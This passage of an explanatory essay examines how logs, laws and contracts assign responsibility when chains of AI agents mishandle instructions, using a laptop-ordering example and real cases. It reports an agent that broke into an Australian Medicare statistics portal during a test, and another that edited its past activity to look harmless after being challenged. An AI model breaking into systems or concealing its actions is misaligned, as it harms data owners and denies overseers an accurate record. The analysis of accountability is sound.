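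The arrangement works less well when no single party runs the whole chain. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's flight-booking example, the operator of each of the three agents could claim to run only its own part. The user's agent started the chain, but its operator cannot make the airline keep or share a record.

Bengio and colleagues write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The EU articles support only part of that claim. Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tampering, and neither does the record-keeping duty in Warner's draft. The Chinese documents they cite support the claim better on some points. For instance, a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee calls on operators to log both "system and user activities", which could include a user's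 instructions.

### What none of them demands

The table compares the EU's three articles, the duties in the June draft and the auditability principle.

| | EU AI Act | AI AGENT Act, June draft | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, but the logging duties start in December 2027 at the earliest | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Voluntary |
| Instruction recorded | Unclear | No | Yes, as an input |
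| Action recorded | If relevant to the three purposes | Yes, in real time | Yes, with its details and result |
| Acknowledgement required | No | No | No |
| Tamper-evidence required | No | No | Yes |
| Retention period | At least six months | None | None |

Suppose all three applied to the laptop order and the orchestrator left the cancellation out of its handoff. A log of actions alone would contain no sign of the omission. A log that met the Singapore principle would contain the manager's message, but nobody would be required to reconcile that message with the supplier's record.

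The three sets of rules also wouldn't require the sub-agent to read its instructions back to the manager while she could still correct them. They mainly cover records that let people reconstruct events later, which helps with investigations and disputes but wouldn't get the order cancelled in time.

The supplier would have no duty to sign a receipt either, so the evidence would come mostly from the companies that built and ran the agent.

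A company that wants these protections has to arrange them itself. Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to cover logging, security, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. The manager's company could also negotiate for copies of every handoff, a read-back of each deadline, limit and prohibition, and a retention period longer than the laptops' warranty.

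## Who is answerable for what an agent does with an instruction?

Suppose an agent orders 200 laptops before the purchasing manager has approved the purchase, and the supplier invoices her company for £180,000. The company will want to know which component failed, who had a duty to prevent the failure, and who must pay. A good log can settle the first question but only help with the other two.

If the manager's message prohibited ordering and the orchestrator left the prohibition out of its handoff, the log shows that the orchestrator failed. It doesn't show whether the orchestrator's provider should have caught such omissions in testing, or whether the manager's company should have kept the ordering password away from its agents. Those answers depend on what each company promised and which precautions were reasonable. Even if the provider was entirely at fault, the manager's company may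 still owe the supplier money.

Mondaq's legal analysis of three incidents from the summer of 2026 warns that the evidence is often held by several parties with conflicting interests. In one incident, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after a person challenged its code. The analysis recommends a "reconstruction test", in which a company picks one important workflow and tries to work out from records alone what instructions and limits the agent received, whom it contacted and which actions needed approval.

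### Responsibility along a chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., February 2026) describes how responsibility could work when agent A delegates a task to B and B delegates part of it to C. A has no contract with C, so it can't check C's work directly or hold C liable. B has to check C's work and give A its own result with signed statements about C's part. A then checks what B did and whether B properly verified C's work. If a mistake by C costs A money, A claims from B, even though C was at fault, and B claims from C.

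In a long chain of agents, a person can't reasonably audit a sub-agent several steps away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks". At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

An AI agent has no money of its own, so "B is liable" has to mean that a person or company answers for B. Suppose one company provides the orchestrator in the laptop case and another provides the sub-agent. The table shows how the scheme applies to three versions of the dispute.

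| What went wrong | What the log shows | Who answers to the manager's company | Claim further down the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous wording.** The manager approves a price of "£900 each", and the invoice adds VAT | Every agent passed on her words unchanged | Unclear | None |
| **Altered instruction.** The orchestrator leaves out the ban on ordering, and the sub-agent orders | The ban is in her message but not in the handoff | The orchestrator's provider | None, because the sub-agent followed its handoff |
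| **Ignored instruction.** The sub-agent receives the ban and orders anyway | The ban is in both | The orchestrator's provider | The orchestrator's provider claims from the sub-agent's provider |

The altered instruction is the easiest case, because whoever failed is also responsible. When the sub-agent ignores the ban, the orchestrator's provider still answers to the manager's company, but it may not recover the whole loss from the sub-agent's provider. The orchestrator contributed to the mistake if it gave the sub-agent permission to order while the ban was in force. Checking the sub-agent's work afterwards would have been too late to stop the order.

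If the same company runs both agents, there is no second claim, since a company can't sue itself. The log would still show the company's engineers which agent to repair.

The ambiguous price is the hardest case. If the company can't reclaim the VAT, the order costs £36,000 more than the manager expected, even though no agent dropped or disobeyed anything. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is too ambiguous to carry out without asking for clarification. If the orchestrator's provider had promised that its agent would do this, the company could claim from the provider. Without such a promise, it is unclear who would be liable under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, because it derives liability from the contracts between the parties.

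### How agency law would divide the cases

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. Software is not a legal person, so a court would probably either treat the order as the company's own act or apply the rules about human agents by analogy.

One of those rules concerns apparent authority. If a principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent is allowed to make a deal, the principal has to honour the deal, even if the principal had privately told the agent not to make it. Because the manager's company gave its agents access to its account with the supplier, the supplier would have a strong case for payment, whether the orchestrator dropped the ban or the sub-agent ignored it.

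The result could change if the supplier received the limits along with the order, as Luitel proposes for shopping agents. A supplier that had received the words "do not buy" could hardly claim it believed the agent had authority to buy.

A much older precedent covers ambiguous instructions. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a buyer asked merchants in Mauritius to ship 500 tons of sugar, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter. They shipped about 400 tons, and he refused it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the merchants had read an ambiguous order reasonably, so the buyer had to take the sugar.

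By that rule, the manager's company would bear the cost of the VAT misunderstanding if the agent's reading was reasonable. But in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2)* (1983), the English Court of Appeal added that someone given an obviously ambiguous instruction may have to ask what it means. The merchants in Mauritius would have waited weeks for a reply, but an AI agent can send the manager a question in seconds, so its provider would have a weaker excuse for letting it guess.

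### Where product liability applies

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof that anyone was careless. An orchestrator that regularly drops prohibitions could count as defective, and so could an agent that ignores them. An agent that chooses one of two reasonable readings of an instruction is a less clear case.

These rules usually cover injury and property damage, not purely financial loss, so they would do little to help the manager's company with an unwanted order. The company would have to sue for breach of contract or, in some circumstances, negligence. The rules could apply to the same defect in a hospital, where an orchestrator that dropped a drug warning could injure a patient.

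The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a US federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app, insofar as they concerned the app's design. That case involved conversations with a chatbot, not a chain of agents carrying out instructions.

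### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about an automated system's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Airline employees later told Moffatt that Air Canada did not allow this.

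Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the damages were $650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares.

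The tribunal decided who had the duty and who had to pay without finding out which component had failed. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it isn't even clear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt didn't need the airline's internal logs, because a screenshot showed what the chatbot had written.

The decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes it as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Because it concerned a customer who relied on a company's chatbot, it helps the supplier in the laptop case more than the manager's company. It also doesn't settle whether a company in Air Canada's position could recover the money from the chatbot's developer.

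A later American ruling suggests that an outsider may sometimes be able to sue the software provider directly. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates. The applicant argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the hiring decision to its tools. The court accepted that this could be a valid claim but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

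### Deployer, developer or user?

Business Law Today concludes from *Moffatt* that companies remain liable for the actions of their AI tools. This places liability on the deployer, the company that uses the agent. The deployer chooses the agent, decides what it can access and benefits from its work, and outsiders can usually identify the deployer. But a small company that uses an agent to buy laptops can't inspect or retrain the model behind it.

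The developer can change the model and may see the same failure across thousands of customers. An Australian government review has suggested a criminal offence for developers, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The "reasonable steps" condition matters because a developer may not know that a customer has given an agent a purchasing password and a vague instruction.

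Software suppliers often use their contracts to make customers responsible for what happens under their accounts. One argument for this is that users leave too much out of their instructions. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, says much of what people call autonomy is agents filling gaps in their instructions. That is a reason to hold the manager partly responsible for an unclear price limit, although Degioanni does not propose making users pay.

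It is a poor reason to blame her for a prohibition that disappeared in a handoff she never saw. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little real control is there mainly to take the blame.

A sensible division would let the outsider claim from the deployer, so the outsider would not have to investigate the whole chain. The deployer could then claim from the developer if the developer's component had failed. But if the developer's contract limits its liability to one month's fees, the deployer could still bear most of a £180,000 loss, even if the log clearly shows which component failed. The user would answer only for their own wording and for approvals they had enough information to give.

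### The Australian health statistics portal

In one incident in 2026, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of the agent involved. As part of an internal test, the company had told the agent to research public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

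Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal, learned of the break-in almost three months later, even though there was no chain of companies to trace. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
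| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

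OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company attributed the delay after the discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI later accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

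The delay left the portal open to anyone else who found the same weakness. It also made OpenAI's account harder to check. Services Australia had to search its own logs from June to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. If it had kept those logs for only 60 days, they would have been gone before the email arrived.

A legal duty to keep records would not have solved this, because OpenAI evidently still had the records in which it found the break-in. It needed to review them sooner and tell the agency promptly. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts the case with the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and contained the incident within an hour. The institute had the easier job because it was monitoring its own experiment, but the comparison shows that a log is much more useful when someone reads it early.

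OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they currently choose whether to notify the victims of such breaches, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

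In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised mandatory reporting and a new regulator. His promise on reporting went further than the review, which recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, so the deadline and penalties are not yet settled.

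### Do approvals show consent to the result?

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a person can approve every step an agent takes without agreeing to where the steps lead. A provider facing a claim could therefore point to a log showing that the user approved all 47 steps, even though nobody authorised the result.

Suppose the manager approves the agent's requests to open an account with a supplier, add the company's payment details, reserve 200 laptops and accept the supplier's terms. Under those terms, a reservation becomes a firm order after 24 hours. The log would contain four genuine approvals, but she never agreed to buy the laptops.

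Huang proposes that the user approve the intended result before approving any steps, as some programming tools already require. The manager could approve "a written offer for 200 laptops, with no obligation to buy". The agent could then compare the supplier's terms with that result, and would have a clear reason to stop before accepting them. If the manager can't specify the result, Huang argues, she has given the agent a licence rather than a task, and someone has to decide who bears the risk.

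This reply works well for purchases but less well for open-ended research, where the user may not know what a good result looks like. The approved result also has to stay in force. Yue's instruction to her email agent specified the result clearly enough, but the agent lost the instruction.

A manager's approvals of an agent's individual steps are useful evidence of what she saw and when, but they don't prove that she intended the final result. If the approval screens hid the consequence that caused the loss, a court or an employer should give the approvals little weight as evidence of her intent.

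### Can a log make an agent look supervised?

The second objection is that a company may treat a detailed log as proof of supervision when nobody could have stopped the agent in time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. The number that clearly described each feature fell sharply from recording an action to putting it right:

| Feature | Documents that clearly described it, out of 63 |
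|---|---|
| Control of the agent's tools | 40 |
| Records of its actions | 37 |
| Points at which someone could intervene | 6 |
| Independent checks of the result | 4 |
| Recovery from a mistake | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

The counts show that outsiders can find out far more about how agents act than about how to get a mistake corrected. They don't measure how often working systems lack the features counted, because the researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail and companies may have safeguards they don't describe publicly.

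If the sub-agent cancels another department's laptop order by mistake, the log records the cancellation accurately, but the head of that department doesn't know about it until the laptops fail to arrive. She then has to discover that an agent was involved, find the right record and prove the mistake, while the people who run the agent hold all the evidence.

She would be even worse off without a log, but the log's existence doesn't give her access to it or anyone to complain to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* treats a log as evidence within a larger procedure, in which someone can demand an explanation, judge it and require a correction. When the order is cancelled, the company could immediately send the department a notice with a reference number and the name of a person who can reinstate it.

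The law can also shift some of the burden of proof to whoever holds the records. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada tried to rely on its contract with the customer but did not produce the relevant terms, so the tribunal rejected that defence. For claims covered by the EU's revised directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, presumes that its product was defective. The injured person still has to know enough to bring a claim. Services Australia, for example, did not know about the break-in until OpenAI's email arrived.
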